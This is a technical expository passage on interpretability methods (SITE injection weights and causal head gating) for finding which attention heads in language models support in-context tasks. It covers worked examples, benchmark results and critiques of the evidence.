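$$a_{\ell j} \leftarrow (1-\alpha_{\ell j})\,a_{\ell j} + \alpha_{\ell j}\,\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The injection weight $\alpha_{\ell j}$ lies between 0, which leaves the head alone, and 1, which replaces its output entirely. (SITE does the blending just before the output projection, but the projection is linear, so blending after it would give the same result.) To keep the weight in this range, SITE computes it with the sigmoid function from a number $\beta_{\ell j}$ that can take any value:

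$$\alpha_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_{\ell j}}}$$

Every $\beta_{\ell j}$ starts at 0, so every head starts with a weight of 0.5. Each training step computes the cross-entropy on one query with its correct answer and updates all the $\beta_{\ell j}$ using Adam with a learning rate of 0.2. Training lasts 400 steps, with no penalty on the weights. Every 50 steps, Park and Rhee measure the loss on up to 100 validation examples, and they keep the weights with the lowest loss. They used these settings for all 12 models and did not tune them.

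In the third stage, the model answers new queries using the learned weights. SITE applies the blend once, at the last token of the prompt, even if the answer is several tokens long. Task information can still reach the later tokens because they attend to keys and values from the blended position.

### How one weight moves

Suppose a head's output consists of just two numbers. On the current prompt it is $(2, 1)$, and the stored activation is $(0, 5)$. With a weight of 0.5, the blend is $(1, 3)$. Suppose also that raising the first number of the blend would increase the loss by 0.1 per unit, and raising the second would reduce it by 0.2 per unit. Writing these slopes as $g = (0.1, -0.2)$, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight is

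$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha} = g \cdot (\bar a - a) = 0.1 \times (-2) + (-0.2) \times 4 = -1.0$$

The sigmoid contributes a factor of $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.25 here, so the slope with respect to $\beta$ is −0.25 and training raises $\beta$. Adam's first step is about as large as the learning rate regardless of the slope's size, so $\beta$ moves to about 0.2 and $\alpha$ to 0.55. The blend becomes $(0.9, 3.2)$, which lowers the loss by about 0.05 if nothing else changes.

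The slope depends on the difference between the stored output and the current one. If a head produces the same output with and without examples, the slope for its weight is zero, even if the head is important to the model's performance. A head that detects the prompt's question-and-answer format might behave this way. SITE can therefore detect only heads whose output changes when the prompt contains examples.

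A head with a small effect can also get a weight near 1. Adam divides each slope by its typical size, so $\beta$ moves about as fast for a head with a tiny but consistent slope as for one with a large slope. At 0.2 per step, 25 steps in the same direction bring $\beta$ to 5 and $\alpha$ to 0.993.

### Blending compared with adding

The LTV adds a multiple of the average head output and leaves the head's own output in place. SITE's blend can be written as $a + \alpha(\bar a - a)$, where $a$ is the head's own output and $\bar a$ is the stored average, so it adds a multiple of the difference between them. At $\alpha = 1$, SITE ablates the head by fully replacing its output with the stored activation.

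This gives the two ends of the scale a fixed meaning, which the LTV's unbounded weights lack. It also means that one weight controls both how much of the stored activation to insert and how much of the head's own output to remove. A head may get a high weight because its stored activation helps, or because its own output does harm when the prompt has no examples. It may get a low weight because the stored activation adds nothing, or because the model needs the head's own output. This last reason probably applies to heads that carry the query word. The stored activation holds little about any particular query, so overwriting such a head's output would remove the word whose antonym the model has to find.

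*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) uses both a scaling and an addition at each head, so the two decisions can be separated. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) instead intervenes at the output projection, where the heads of a layer combine. It fits its corrections by ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large coefficients. This needs no backward passes through the model, but it gives researchers no weights for individual heads to interpret.

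### Benchmark results

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so SITE learns 1,024 weights per task. SITE averaged 90.0% over the 57 tasks that Todd and colleagues released with the function vector. The same model scored 9.9% with no examples in the prompt and 76.8% with ten. LoRA, which trained about 3.4 million parameters, reached 86.8%.

SITE's margins are smaller on harder tasks. It scored 47.3% on ANLI, where the model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about a third. It scored 38.8% on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options, and 58.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. LoRA did slightly better on both.

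On the 57 tasks, SITE beat ten-example prompting in all 12 models, which range from 4 to 70 billion parameters. The average gain ranged from about 10 points for Qwen3-8B to about 14 for Qwen3-32B.

A few tasks account for much of this gain. In 29 of the 57 tasks, the answer does not appear in the prompt and the model has to produce it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the whole advantage on these 29 comes from five tasks about the letters in a word:

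| Task | Ten examples | SITE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the letter after the word's first letter | 5.5% | 99.2% |
| Give the last letter as a capital | 20.9% | 94.0% |
| Give the second letter as a capital | 32.1% | 97.4% |
| Give the last letter in lower case | 35.7% | 95.9% |
| Count the letters | 33.7% | 83.0% |

On the other 24 tasks, the average difference is close to zero. SITE scored 69.1% on antonyms, against 69.9% with ten examples, and was clearly worse at translating into German (68.6% against 76.1%). SITE scored higher on all of the remaining 28 tasks, which ask the model to pick the answer out of the prompt. The gain was as little as one point for picking the first of three words, and it was 58 points for picking the middle one of five.

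For antonyms, then, SITE has roughly the same effect as the examples would have had. But with the ten-example prompts that supply the stored activations, the model gets the next letter right only 5.5% of the time, so SITE's additional ability on the letter tasks must come from training on labelled answers. Park and colleagues also tried prompts with up to 100 examples, which matched SITE on news classification but did far worse at finding the middle word of five. SITE also has more data than ten-example prompting, since it uses examples from 50 prompts and then trains on more queries.

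The comparison with function vectors has a similar limitation. Park and Rhee originally reported scores on antonyms of 50.6% for the function vector, 64.5% for Multimodal Task Vectors and 71.2% for SITE. They ran the function vector with settings chosen for Llama 2 7B, which has the same number of layers and heads as the model they tested, and the function vector reached only 2.2% on translation into French. Better settings might have narrowed the gap.

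SITE's advantage in computing time is clearer. Preparing a function vector and classifying 1,000 news articles with it took about 270 minutes on one graphics processor, mostly because the method patches heads one at a time. SITE took 22 minutes, including training, and ten-example prompting took 25.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that SITE needs labelled data. They found that 30 to 50 examples were generally enough, though they did not include this in their main experiments, and even that many may be hard to get for a new task. SITE also needs access to a model's internal activations, so it can't be used on proprietary models. Park and colleagues did not test it on multi-step reasoning or long text generation.

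### Replacing only the selected heads

To test whether the heads with high weights are the important ones, which high accuracy doesn't show, Park and colleagues rounded the weights. If a head's weight was above 0.5, they replaced its output with its stored activation, and they left the other heads alone. They then replaced only the outputs of heads with weights at or below 0.5.

| Benchmark | No intervention | Heads above 0.5 replaced | Other heads replaced |
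| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 57 function-vector tasks | 9.9% | 88.9% | 3.7% |
| ANLI | 0.0% | 46.9% | 0.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 18.0% | 37.8% | 7.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 16.4% | 55.7% | 13.7% |

Rounding the weights lowered the score on the 57 tasks only slightly, from 90.0% to 88.9%. Most weights were already near 0 or 1, so SITE had nearly learned a binary mask, a set of on-or-off head weights that other methods learn directly. On three of the four benchmarks, replacing the other heads made the model perform worse than replacing none. Park and colleagues conclude that the weights identify the heads relevant to the task.

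The result shows that the choice of heads to receive the stored activations matters a great deal. It is weaker evidence that the other heads hold no task information. Training left those heads mostly intact, and some of them probably carry the query word, so overwriting them all would ruin the answer even if their stored activations described the task perfectly. The comparison also covers only two sets of heads, chosen by training to be as good and as bad as possible for replacement. A random half of the heads would give a more neutral baseline.

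The selected set is also very large. About half of all heads get weights above 0.5, roughly 500 in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Todd and colleagues built a function vector for GPT-J from ten heads. SITE's training doesn't favour a small set, so a head that helps very slightly can get a weight near 1, as the essential heads do. Accuracy stays above 80% when SITE is confined to the first or the middle third of the layers, so many of the selected heads can't be indispensable.

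Many of the weights may be due to chance. Each training step uses a single query, so the slope for a head with no consistent effect could change sign at random. Over 400 steps of 0.2, such a random walk would typically take $\beta$ about 4 units from zero ($0.2 \times \sqrt{400}$), or somewhat less, because the slopes shrink as the sigmoid flattens. When $\beta$ is only 2 units from zero, $\alpha$ is already 0.88 or 0.12. Irrelevant heads would therefore drift towards the two ends in about equal numbers, much like the pattern Park and colleagues observed. As with the LTV, repeated training runs would show which weights are stable.

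### Borrowing heads from another task

In a second experiment, Park and colleagues took the queries and stored activations from one task but used the weights learned for another task to choose which heads to insert the activations into. If the same heads served every task, this swap would make little difference.

| Task tested | Own heads | Heads from a similar task | Heads from an opposite or unrelated task |
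| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick the adjective from five words | 94.3% | 96.7% (adjective from three) | 4.8% (verb from five) |
| Pick the verb from five words | 98.1% | 98.6% (verb from three) | 1.0% (adjective from three) |
| Pick the alphabetically first of five | 84.8% | 42.4% (first of three) | 5.7% (last of five) |
| Pick the alphabetically last of five | 39.0% | 31.4% (last of three) | 0.0% (first of five) |
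| English to French | 81.2% | 80.7% (English to German) | 34.0% (musician to instrument) |
| English to German | 68.2% | 71.4% (English to French) | 23.6% (previous item in a sequence) |
| English to Spanish | 82.9% | 84.4% (English to French) | 39.1% (musician to instrument) |

Heads selected for one of the three translation tasks work almost as well for the other two, but heads selected for one selection task don't work for the opposite one. The model picks the adjective 94.3% of the time when its activations for that task are inserted into the heads selected for it, but only 4.8% of the time when they are inserted into the heads selected for picking the verb. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the roles of heads depend strongly on the task.

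The adjective task drops to 4.8% with the heads from the opposite task, picking a verb, which is below the 20% that guessing among the five words would give. French translation still reaches 34.0% with the heads from the task of naming a musician's instrument. This difference is odd because picking an adjective and picking a verb both require the model to compare parts of speech and copy one word from a list, so one would expect them to share more mechanisms than translation and instrument naming do.

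One explanation is that the choice of heads itself determines which task the model performs. SITE trains the weights on right answers, so the pattern of overwritten and intact heads could make the model pick the verb more or less regardless of which activations are inserted. The model would then avoid the adjective and score below chance. Accuracy alone can't confirm this, since the model might also have scored low by producing something that wasn't in the list. Counting how often it answered with a verb would help test this explanation.

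Similarity between tasks doesn't predict every result. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads for French translation score 100% on lowercasing a word's first letter. In Mixtral 8x7B, the heads for capitalising a word score 80.6% on French translation, close to the 82.2% from the heads for translation itself.

The heads learned for a task aren't always the best ones for it. On picking the alphabetically first of three words, Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.9% with the heads learned for that task and 86.7% with those learned for the five-word version. Training on the three-word task didn't find the better set, so a low weight doesn't show that a head is useless for the task.

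*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* also separates the choice of heads from the choice of what to insert, in Gemma 2 2B. Selecting heads by average indirect effect picks a compact group around layers 12 to 15, while selecting them by how far their outputs differ from what is expected mostly picks heads in layers 6 to 9. The two selections overlap little, and neither is consistently better. For most tasks, the best result comes from taking the heads from one method and the inserted vector from the other. On antonyms, one such combination reached 82%, compared with 57% and 76% for the two methods alone. Different groups of heads can evidently work as insertion points for the same task.

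### Inserting random vectors

Park and colleagues tested how much the stored activations themselves contribute by replacing them with random vectors and retraining the weights the same way.

| Benchmark | SITE with stored activations | SITE with random vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57 function-vector tasks | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| ANLI | 47.3% | 40.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 38.8% | 34.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 58.0% | 50.5% |

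The stored activations helped on every benchmark, and Park and colleagues conclude that both the activations and the learned weights are crucial. But random vectors, which contain no information about the task, still produced 73 of the 80 points that SITE gains on the 57 tasks. They also beat ten-example prompting, at 76.8%. Park and colleagues suggest that the random vectors act as a simple form of fine-tuning, in which each head receives a fixed vector and training sets only the vector's strength.

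SITE evidently keeps most of its success on these tasks even when there is no task information to return to the heads that normally carry it. A high weight is therefore poor evidence that a head carries the task when the model reads examples. The cross-task results also suggest that much of the instruction lies in the pattern of weights.

Part of that instruction may consist of removing heads. A weight of $\alpha$ scales the head's own output by $1-\alpha$, whatever SITE inserts. If the inserted vector is small compared with that output, the blend does nearly nothing except shrink the output, so the injection weight works almost like a gate. Learning gates directly, without inserting anything, isolates the effect of removing a head from the effect of a replacement.

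## Learning how much of each head to keep

Causal head gating (CHG) learns a gate between 0 and 1 for each attention head to find which heads the frozen model doesn't need. Nam and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in 2025.

### The gate and the loss

CHG scales each head's result just before the output projection, which is equivalent to scaling the head output, so the layer's update becomes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j=1}^{J} G_{\ell j}\,a_{\ell j}$$

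where $G_{\ell j}$ is the gate for head $j$ in layer $\ell$. SITE and the function vector intervene only at the last token, but a CHG gate applies at every token position. CHG can therefore also detect heads that do their work earlier in the prompt, for example by linking the two words of each worked example.

Nam and colleagues fit the gates by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the correct text:

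$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P(y \mid x;\, G)$$

Here $D$ is a dataset that defines the task, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the text that should follow it. If $y$ is several tokens long, its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, each predicted from the prompt and the correct tokens before it. An answer of two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 50% and 80%, has a loss of $0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91$. This is the same next-token prediction that language models are trained on, so any dataset of prompts and correct continuations can be used.

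Setting a gate to 0 is equivalent to zero ablation, so CHG shares the weakness that led Wang and colleagues to avoid zero ablation. If a head contributes the same vector on every prompt and the rest of the model depends on that vector, setting the head's gate to 0 will make the answer worse. The head will then appear to matter for the task even though it carries no information about the task.

### Why one fit is not enough

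If minimising this loss leaves a gate near 1, the head may be helping, so that closing the gate would make the answers worse. Or the head may have no effect on the answers. The loss then has no slope with respect to the gate, so the gate stays near its starting value. The gate's final value doesn't distinguish these two cases. The weights of the Learnable Task Vector had the same problem.

Nam and colleagues solve it by adding a small push that acts on every gate equally. Each gate is the sigmoid of an unbounded number $z_{\ell j}$, called its logit, just as SITE computes $\alpha$ from $\beta$. The full loss is

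$$\mathcal{L}(G;\lambda) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(G) - \lambda \sum_{\ell, j} \text{clip}(z_{\ell j}, -C, C)$$

The clip function returns $z$ if it lies between $-C$ and $C$, and the nearer bound otherwise. Nam and colleagues write the penalty more compactly, as a clipped inverse sigmoid of the gate. The version here follows *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which adapts CHG to study why language models answer questions when they should respond "I don't know".

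When $\lambda$ is positive, raising a logit lowers the loss, so the penalty pushes every gate towards 1, while a negative $\lambda$ pushes every gate towards 0. Nam and colleagues call this L1 regularisation, although the usual L1 penalty acts on the absolute size of a parameter and can only shrink it.

CHG then fits the gates three times:

1. With $\lambda = 0$, the gates change only to improve the model's performance on the task.
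2. Starting from the result, a fit with $\lambda > 0$ encourages the model to keep heads. Its gates are called $G^+$.
3. Starting again from the result of step 1, a fit with $\lambda < 0$ encourages the model to drop heads. Its gates are called $G^-$.

Both penalised fits start from the same gates, so that any difference between them comes from the direction in which the penalty pushes the gates. If they started from different gates, they might settle on different groups of heads for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

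### Why irrelevant gates drift and needed gates hold

The slope $s$ of the task loss with respect to a head's gate is negative if the head helps, because opening the gate lowers the loss, positive if the head does harm, and zero if it has no effect. At a single position, $s = g \cdot a$, where $a$ is the head's output and $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the scaled output that the head adds to the hidden state. SITE's slope, $g \cdot (\bar a - a)$, is zero when a head's output is the same with and without examples. Because $s$ can be nonzero in that case, CHG can detect a head that recognises the prompt's format or helps to produce the answer.

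The sigmoid contributes a factor of $G(1-G)$. As long as the logit is between the two bounds, the slope of the full loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = G(1-G)\,s - \lambda$$

Gradient descent moves the logit in the opposite direction. With a learning rate of $\eta$, each step changes it by

$$\Delta z = \eta\,\big[\lambda - G(1-G)\,s\big]$$

For an irrelevant head, $s = 0$, so the logit moves by the same amount, $\eta\lambda$, at every step, upwards in one fit and downwards in the other. It stops when it reaches a bound, because the clipped penalty is flat there.

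Now take a helpful head with $s = -2$ and a push towards 0 with $\lambda = -0.1$. The change is $\eta\,[2G(1-G) - 0.1]$. When the gate is half open, the bracket is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, so the gate opens further. At 0.99 the bracket is about $-0.08$, so the gate closes slightly. The two effects balance where $G(1-G) = 0.05$, which is at a gate of about 0.95. The same calculation for a harmful head, with $s = 2$ and a push towards 1, gives 0.05. If the bounds are at $C = 4$, so that the push stops at gates of about 0.98 and 0.02, the two fits end as follows:

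| Slope $s$ of the task loss | Gate with $\lambda = 0.1$ | Gate with $\lambda = -0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 (head helps) | 0.98 or higher | 0.95 |
| 0 (head has no effect) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 (head does harm) | 0.05 | 0.02 or lower |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the effect of $\lambda$. Since $G(1-G)$ is never more than 0.25, a helpful head's gate can stay open only if the magnitude of the head's slope is at least four times that of $\lambda$. Below that, the gate gradually closes, as it would for a head that did nothing. In CHG, an "irrelevant" head is therefore one whose effect is too small to outweigh the chosen penalty, and a larger $\lambda$ will result in fewer facilitating heads.

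The helpful head has another balance point at a gate of about 0.05, but it is unstable. If the gate starts anywhere below that value, it closes completely, even though the head is just as useful. This is another reason to start from the unpenalised fit, in which a helpful head's gate can only open.

Nam and colleagues clip the penalty to keep the task loss dominant. Without the bounds, training could lower the total loss without limit by sending every logit to minus infinity, even if the model's answers got worse. With $C = 4$ and $\lambda = -0.1$, closing a fully open gate reduces the penalty by at most 0.8, so a head that lowers the task loss by more than that is worth keeping. Taken literally, the formula also means that the penalty does not move a gate whose logit is already outside the bounds, so an irrelevant head has to start between them for the test to work.

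### Three scores for each head

The two sets of gates separate three roles. A facilitating head supports the task, and its gate stays high even under the push towards 0. An interfering head harms performance, and its gate stays low even under the push towards 1. The gate of an irrelevant head follows the push in both fits. Nam and colleagues give every head a graded score for each role:

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of ablation |
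| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ | No change |

The running text of their paper gives irrelevance as $G^-(1 - G^+)$, which differs from the formula in its table. This product is large only if a gate stays open when pushed towards 0 and closes when pushed towards 1, which is the reverse of what an irrelevant head does. The formula in the table fits the definition, so it is the right one to use.

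Three examples show how the scores work:

| $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitation | Interference | Irrelevance | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.095 | Facilitating |
| 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.951 | Irrelevant |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.049 | Interfering |

The head in the middle row is clearly irrelevant, since its gate ended close to its maximum in one fit and close to its minimum in the other. The formula in the text would give it an irrelevance score of 0.0006.

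That formula does measure something, though. Adding up the three scores gives

$$G^- + (1 - G^+) + G^+(1-G^-) = 1 + G^-(1-G^+)$$

so the misprinted product is the amount by which the scores exceed 1. It is close to zero in all three examples, and a large value would mean that a head counts as both facilitating and interfering. Nam and colleagues mention that $G^+$ and $G^-$ occasionally diverge and suggest that richer interactions between heads may be the reason. They probably mean cases like this, because the gates of irrelevant heads diverge by design.

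The package description on PyPI, the public index of Python software, *Causal Head Gating (CHG)*, differs from the paper in two ways, so anyone using the published code should check the labels. In the description, a positive penalty pushes gates towards 0, whereas in the paper a positive $\lambda$ pushes them towards 1. The description also lists heads with one high and one low gate as interfering and heads with two low gates as irrelevant, while the paper's table reverses these two labels.

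### What happens to redundant heads

The slopes above were fixed numbers, but in a model the slope for one gate depends on all the other gates. This affects the scores of the two redundant heads from the first section, which give an answer margin of $4(a + b - ab)$. Suppose the task loss falls in proportion to the rise in the margin. Opening gate $a$ raises the margin at a rate of $4(1-b)$, so it reduces the loss very little when $b$ is nearly open.

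Under the push towards 0, both gates begin to close. If $b$ falls slightly further than $a$, head $a$ becomes more useful and its gate closes more slowly, while head $b$ becomes less useful and its gate closes faster. The difference grows until $b$ is closed and $a$ is open. Under the push towards 1, both gates stay open. CHG therefore classifies head $a$ as facilitating and head $b$ as irrelevant, although the two are interchangeable. A slightly different start would have reversed the labels.

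The cooperating pair, with a margin of $4ab$, does not have this problem. The margin has a slope of 4 with respect to each gate when the other is open, so both gates stay open under a moderate push toward closing, and both heads count as facilitating.

This is an improvement on ablating heads one at a time, which made both redundant heads look useless. CHG keeps at least one of them, because whether it removes a head depends on which others are already gone. But a high $G^-$ means only that a head is needed within the set of heads kept in that fit. The model may also be able to do the task with another set that doesn't include it. Nam and colleagues accept this and describe a head's role as dependent on which other heads are active. For the same reason, they fit the gates repeatedly with different random seeds, and the results vary considerably between seeds.

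### Testing the roles by ablation

Nam and colleagues applied CHG to four models from Meta's Llama 3 family: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B, and a version of the 3B model trained to follow instructions. The tasks were mathematical problems from OpenMathInstruct-2 (a large set of problems with worked solutions), commonsense questions from CommonsenseQA, and syntax tasks from BIG-Bench (a broad collection of language-model tests). They fitted the gates with ten random seeds for each combination of model and task.

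They first checked whether ablating heads has the effects that the roles predict. They ranked the heads from highest to lowest on each of the three scores. Starting from the $G^+$ gates, they worked down each ranking for up to 50 heads and compared the log-probability of the correct text when those heads' gates were set to 1 and when they were set to 0. They chose $G^+$ over $G^-$ as the baseline because it leaves more heads running.

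The results followed the predictions in every model and task. Ablating facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, ablating irrelevant heads left it nearly unchanged, and ablating interfering heads raised it until no strongly interfering heads were left in the ranking. The plots extend down to −3 for syntax and commonsense and −150 for mathematics. A drop of 3 makes the correct answer about 20 times less likely. The scale for mathematics is much larger partly because small losses on each of several hundred tokens add up.

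Removing the irrelevant heads did little, so the damage from removing facilitating heads can't be a general effect of switching off any 50 heads. However, the test is not fully independent, because the gates were fitted to the same quantity it measures, the log-probability of the correct text, and closing the irrelevant heads had already done little harm in the removal fit. The test mainly confirms that the optimisation worked and that rounding the gates to 0 or 1 doesn't undo the result.

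The test also measures each head's effect in a model whose interfering heads are already mostly closed. Ablating the same heads in the intact model would come closer to answering the question most researchers have. In their adaptation, Nguyen and colleagues made the test somewhat stricter by running it on data they had not used for fitting and comparing the ranked removals with 20 random ones.

### How many heads have each role

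Nam and colleagues count a head as having a role if its score for that role is at least 0.5. Across the four models, the shares were:

| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant | Remaining heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% | 11.4% |
| Commonsense | 27.4% | 64.6% | 8.0% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% | 8.4% |

The remaining heads are either interfering or have no score as high as 0.5.

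For syntax and commonsense, Nam and colleagues conclude that compact circuits are enough and that the models contain redundant ones. "Compact" is relative here, since a quarter of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B is about 260, roughly half as many as SITE selects in the same model.

They attribute the larger share for mathematics to the complexity of the task, which needs many steps of hidden computation. This is plausible, but the loss itself may also contribute. A head that lowers the loss by 0.002 per token lowers the total loss by 0.002 for a one-token answer and by 0.6 for a 300-token solution. With the invented value of $\lambda = -0.1$ from the earlier example, a slope has to exceed 0.4 to keep a gate open, so this head would count as irrelevant for the short answer and facilitating for the long one. This effect would arise if the loss is summed over the tokens of each answer, as in the formula,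 and $\lambda$ is the same for all tasks. Fitting the gates to only the final answer of each problem, or scaling $\lambda$ with the length of the target, would show how much of the difference remains.

Worked solutions also contain more than mathematics. Nam and colleagues note that solving these problems requires heads for English comprehension, step-by-step reasoning and LaTeX, the notation used for the formulas. Some heads may be facilitating because they help to predict ordinary words or close a bracket. The 52.6% is therefore better read as the share of heads that help the model predict worked solutions than as the share that do mathematics.

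Changing the task and the loss can also change the shares greatly. Nguyen and colleagues put gates on the multilayer perceptrons as well as the heads, and fitted the gates to the difference between the model's tendency to answer and its tendency to abstain. In ten models, they found that between 2.0% and 11.8% of the components mattered for this decision. On average, a quarter of those components were multilayer perceptrons, which the original CHG cannot identify because it does not gate them.

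### Agreement between models

The distribution of scores was very similar in all four models, despite their different sizes and training. Nam and colleagues computed the correlation between every pair of models for each task and each of the three scores, a total of 54 comparisons. The average correlation was 99.2% and the lowest was 94.92%.

Llama 3.2 1B has 512 heads, the 3B models have 672 and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024, so for most pairs of models the heads can't be matched one to one. The correlations must therefore compare the overall shape of the distributions. They show that the models have similar patterns of high and low scores, but not that they use the same heads. Only the two 3B models could be compared head by head, which would test whether instruction training leaves a head's role unchanged.

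Correlation can also make the agreement look stronger than it is. It ignores differences in overall level and spread, and score distributions that rise steadily from low to high tend to correlate anyway. The four models are also closely related, so the agreement may not extend to unrelated models. One of the 3B models is a further-trained version of the other, and Nam and colleagues describe the 1B model as distilled from the 8B one, meaning it learned partly by imitating the larger model's outputs.

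### Comparison with heads found by patching

As a stronger check, Nam and colleagues tested whether CHG agrees with a method that works differently. They replicated two earlier patching studies in the instruction-trained Llama 3.2 3B and looked up the facilitation scores of the heads that patching identified.

The first comparison used function vectors. Todd and colleagues averaged over six tasks and selected the heads whose average indirect effect was more than three standard deviations above the mean.

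The other comparison used abstract patterns. After examples such as "flow^Started^flow", the model has to infer that the third word repeats the first (the ABA rule). In other prompts, the third word repeats the second (ABB). *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning in large language models* (2025), which shares two authors with the CHG paper, had described three types of head that carry out this task. Abstraction heads represent each word by its place in the pattern, induction heads determine which place the missing word should copy, and retrieval heads retrieve the word itself. Nam and colleagues identified them by patching between prompts that differed either in the rule or in the words, and kept the heads with a statistically significant effect on the model's answer.

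In both comparisons, the heads found by patching had higher facilitation scores on average than the remaining heads. The $t$ statistic, which is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error, was 8.52 for function vectors and 11.18 for the abstract patterns. If the groups had the same true average, values this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million times.

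For these comparisons, Nam and colleagues fitted the gates 10 times for each function-vector task and 20 times for each pattern task, and gave each head its highest facilitation score across the fits. They reason that if a model has several sufficient sets of heads, a head may look irrelevant in one fit and facilitating in another, and the maximum captures whether it belongs to any of the sets. The toy example of redundant heads supports this, because averaging over fits would give each of the two interchangeable heads a middling score even though either one is sufficient.

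A high maximum is weak evidence about an individual head, because taking the maximum makes high scores much easier to reach. If a head has a one in ten chance of being facilitating in any one fit, and the fits are independent, its chance of being facilitating at least once is 65% in 10 fits and 88% in 20. In the same 3B model, 68% to 74% of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitation in at least one of the ten fits on syntax, commonsense and mathematics. The rate may be different for the function-vector tasks, but if it is similar, even a head picked at random would probably pass.

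This objection doesn't invalidate the comparison between groups, because taking the maximum raises the scores of both. The maximum may even shrink the difference, since scores can't exceed 1 and many ordinary heads will already be close to 1. So the $t$ values are still good evidence that heads found by patching are more likely than others to belong to some sufficient set.

They are weaker evidence that these heads are usually needed. A head that scores 0.95 in one fit and 0.05 in the other nine has a maximum of 0.95 and an average of 0.14. A head that scores 0.7 every time has a lower maximum, but the model depends on it far more consistently. Ranking by the maximum favours heads whose scores vary a lot. If patching tends to pick out such heads, the groups' maximum scores would differ even if their average facilitation were the same. Reporting the average score and the share of fits with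 a score above 0.5, alongside the maximum, would show whether this is the case. A large $t$ value also doesn't measure how far apart the groups are, since it grows with the number of heads as well as with the difference.

The test checks whether heads found by patching have high facilitation scores, but it does not measure how many high-scoring heads patching also finds. Nam and colleagues expect patching to miss many relevant heads but make few false identifications, and they expect CHG to do the opposite. On this view, patching missed any head that has a high facilitation score but no patching effect.

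For the function-vector tasks, another explanation follows from the design of the two methods. The average indirect effect detects only information that depends on the correct pairing of words and answers, whereas CHG measures everything the model needs to produce the answer. As Nam and colleagues acknowledge, the heads needed for antonyms include both those that infer the task from the examples and those that produce the opposite word, and CHG can't distinguish between the two. A head that produces the opposite word can be essential and still have no average indirect effect, because it works the same way in the clean and shuffled runs. Nam and colleagues developed a contrastive version of CHG to separate these functions.

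A high facilitation score is less specific than a high patching effect for locating task information. It narrows the search to heads the model uses in at least one working configuration, but it does not show what any of them contributes.

### What CHG makes easier

CHG's main practical advantage is that it can use problems as they are, without the matched pairs of prompts that activation patching requires. Such pairs are hard to devise outside simple tasks. Nam and colleagues cite two problems from a mathematics benchmark, one about an infinite sum of cosines and the other about the complex solutions of a quadratic equation. No shared template could cover both, and it isn't clear which words a researcher should change to remove the information needed to solve either one.

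They also describe the method as needing no labelled data. This is true in that nobody has to annotate the model's activations or say in advance what a head might be doing, as one would for a probe, but the loss still requires a correct continuation for every prompt.

The loss covers every token of the target, so a researcher can fit gates to a full worked solution, whereas patching studies usually measure a single answer token. During fitting, though, the model is always given the correct text up to the token it has to predict. CHG therefore finds the heads that help the model follow a given solution. Testing whether the same heads let it reach a solution by itself, when an early mistake can make the later steps wrong, would require generating answers with the gates in place.

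Fitting the gates takes little compute because the model stays frozen and each head adds only one parameter. Nam and colleagues say that fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. Patching heads one at a time, by contrast, takes longer the more heads a model has. The example on the code package's PyPI page fits ten sets of gates together, with 500 updates without the penalty and 500 with it.

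That example may not match the paper's settings. Nam and colleagues advise that multiple fits may be necessary, because a single fit may credit either of two redundant heads. Each seed requires three optimisations, one unpenalised and two penalised, so a reliable analysis with ten seeds requires 30 per task. This is still manageable for the models they tested.

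## Making head weights sparse or binary

CHG's gates can take any value between 0 and 1, so Nam and colleagues need a cut-off of 0.5 to turn graded scores into roles. Other methods push each gate to exactly 0 or 1 during training, which gives a plain list of heads. Most of these methods come from pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller or faster.

### What a gate of 0.4 means

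Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and one head supplies most of the evidence for the right one. With that head's gate at $G$, let the answer margin be $8G - 1$:

| Gate | Margin | Probability of the right answer | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 7 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The head already provides nearly all of its benefit at a gate of 0.4. With a penalty of $0.8G$ added to encourage small gates, the total is lowest at 0.4, because opening the gate further would increase the penalty more than it reduces the loss. This value depends on the penalty chosen, and it doesn't mean that the model needs 40% of the head or needs the head on 40% of prompts. A gate might also stop at 0.4 because the head helps on some prompts and does harm on others, or because training ended too early.

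A penalty on the number of open gates avoids this problem. If every open gate adds a penalty of 0.8 regardless of its value, the total is 0.80 with the gate fully open, 0.91 with the gate at 0.4, and 1.31 with it closed, so it is best to keep the head at full strength. The penalty is also easy to interpret, since it is how much the loss must rise when a head is removed for that head to be worth keeping.

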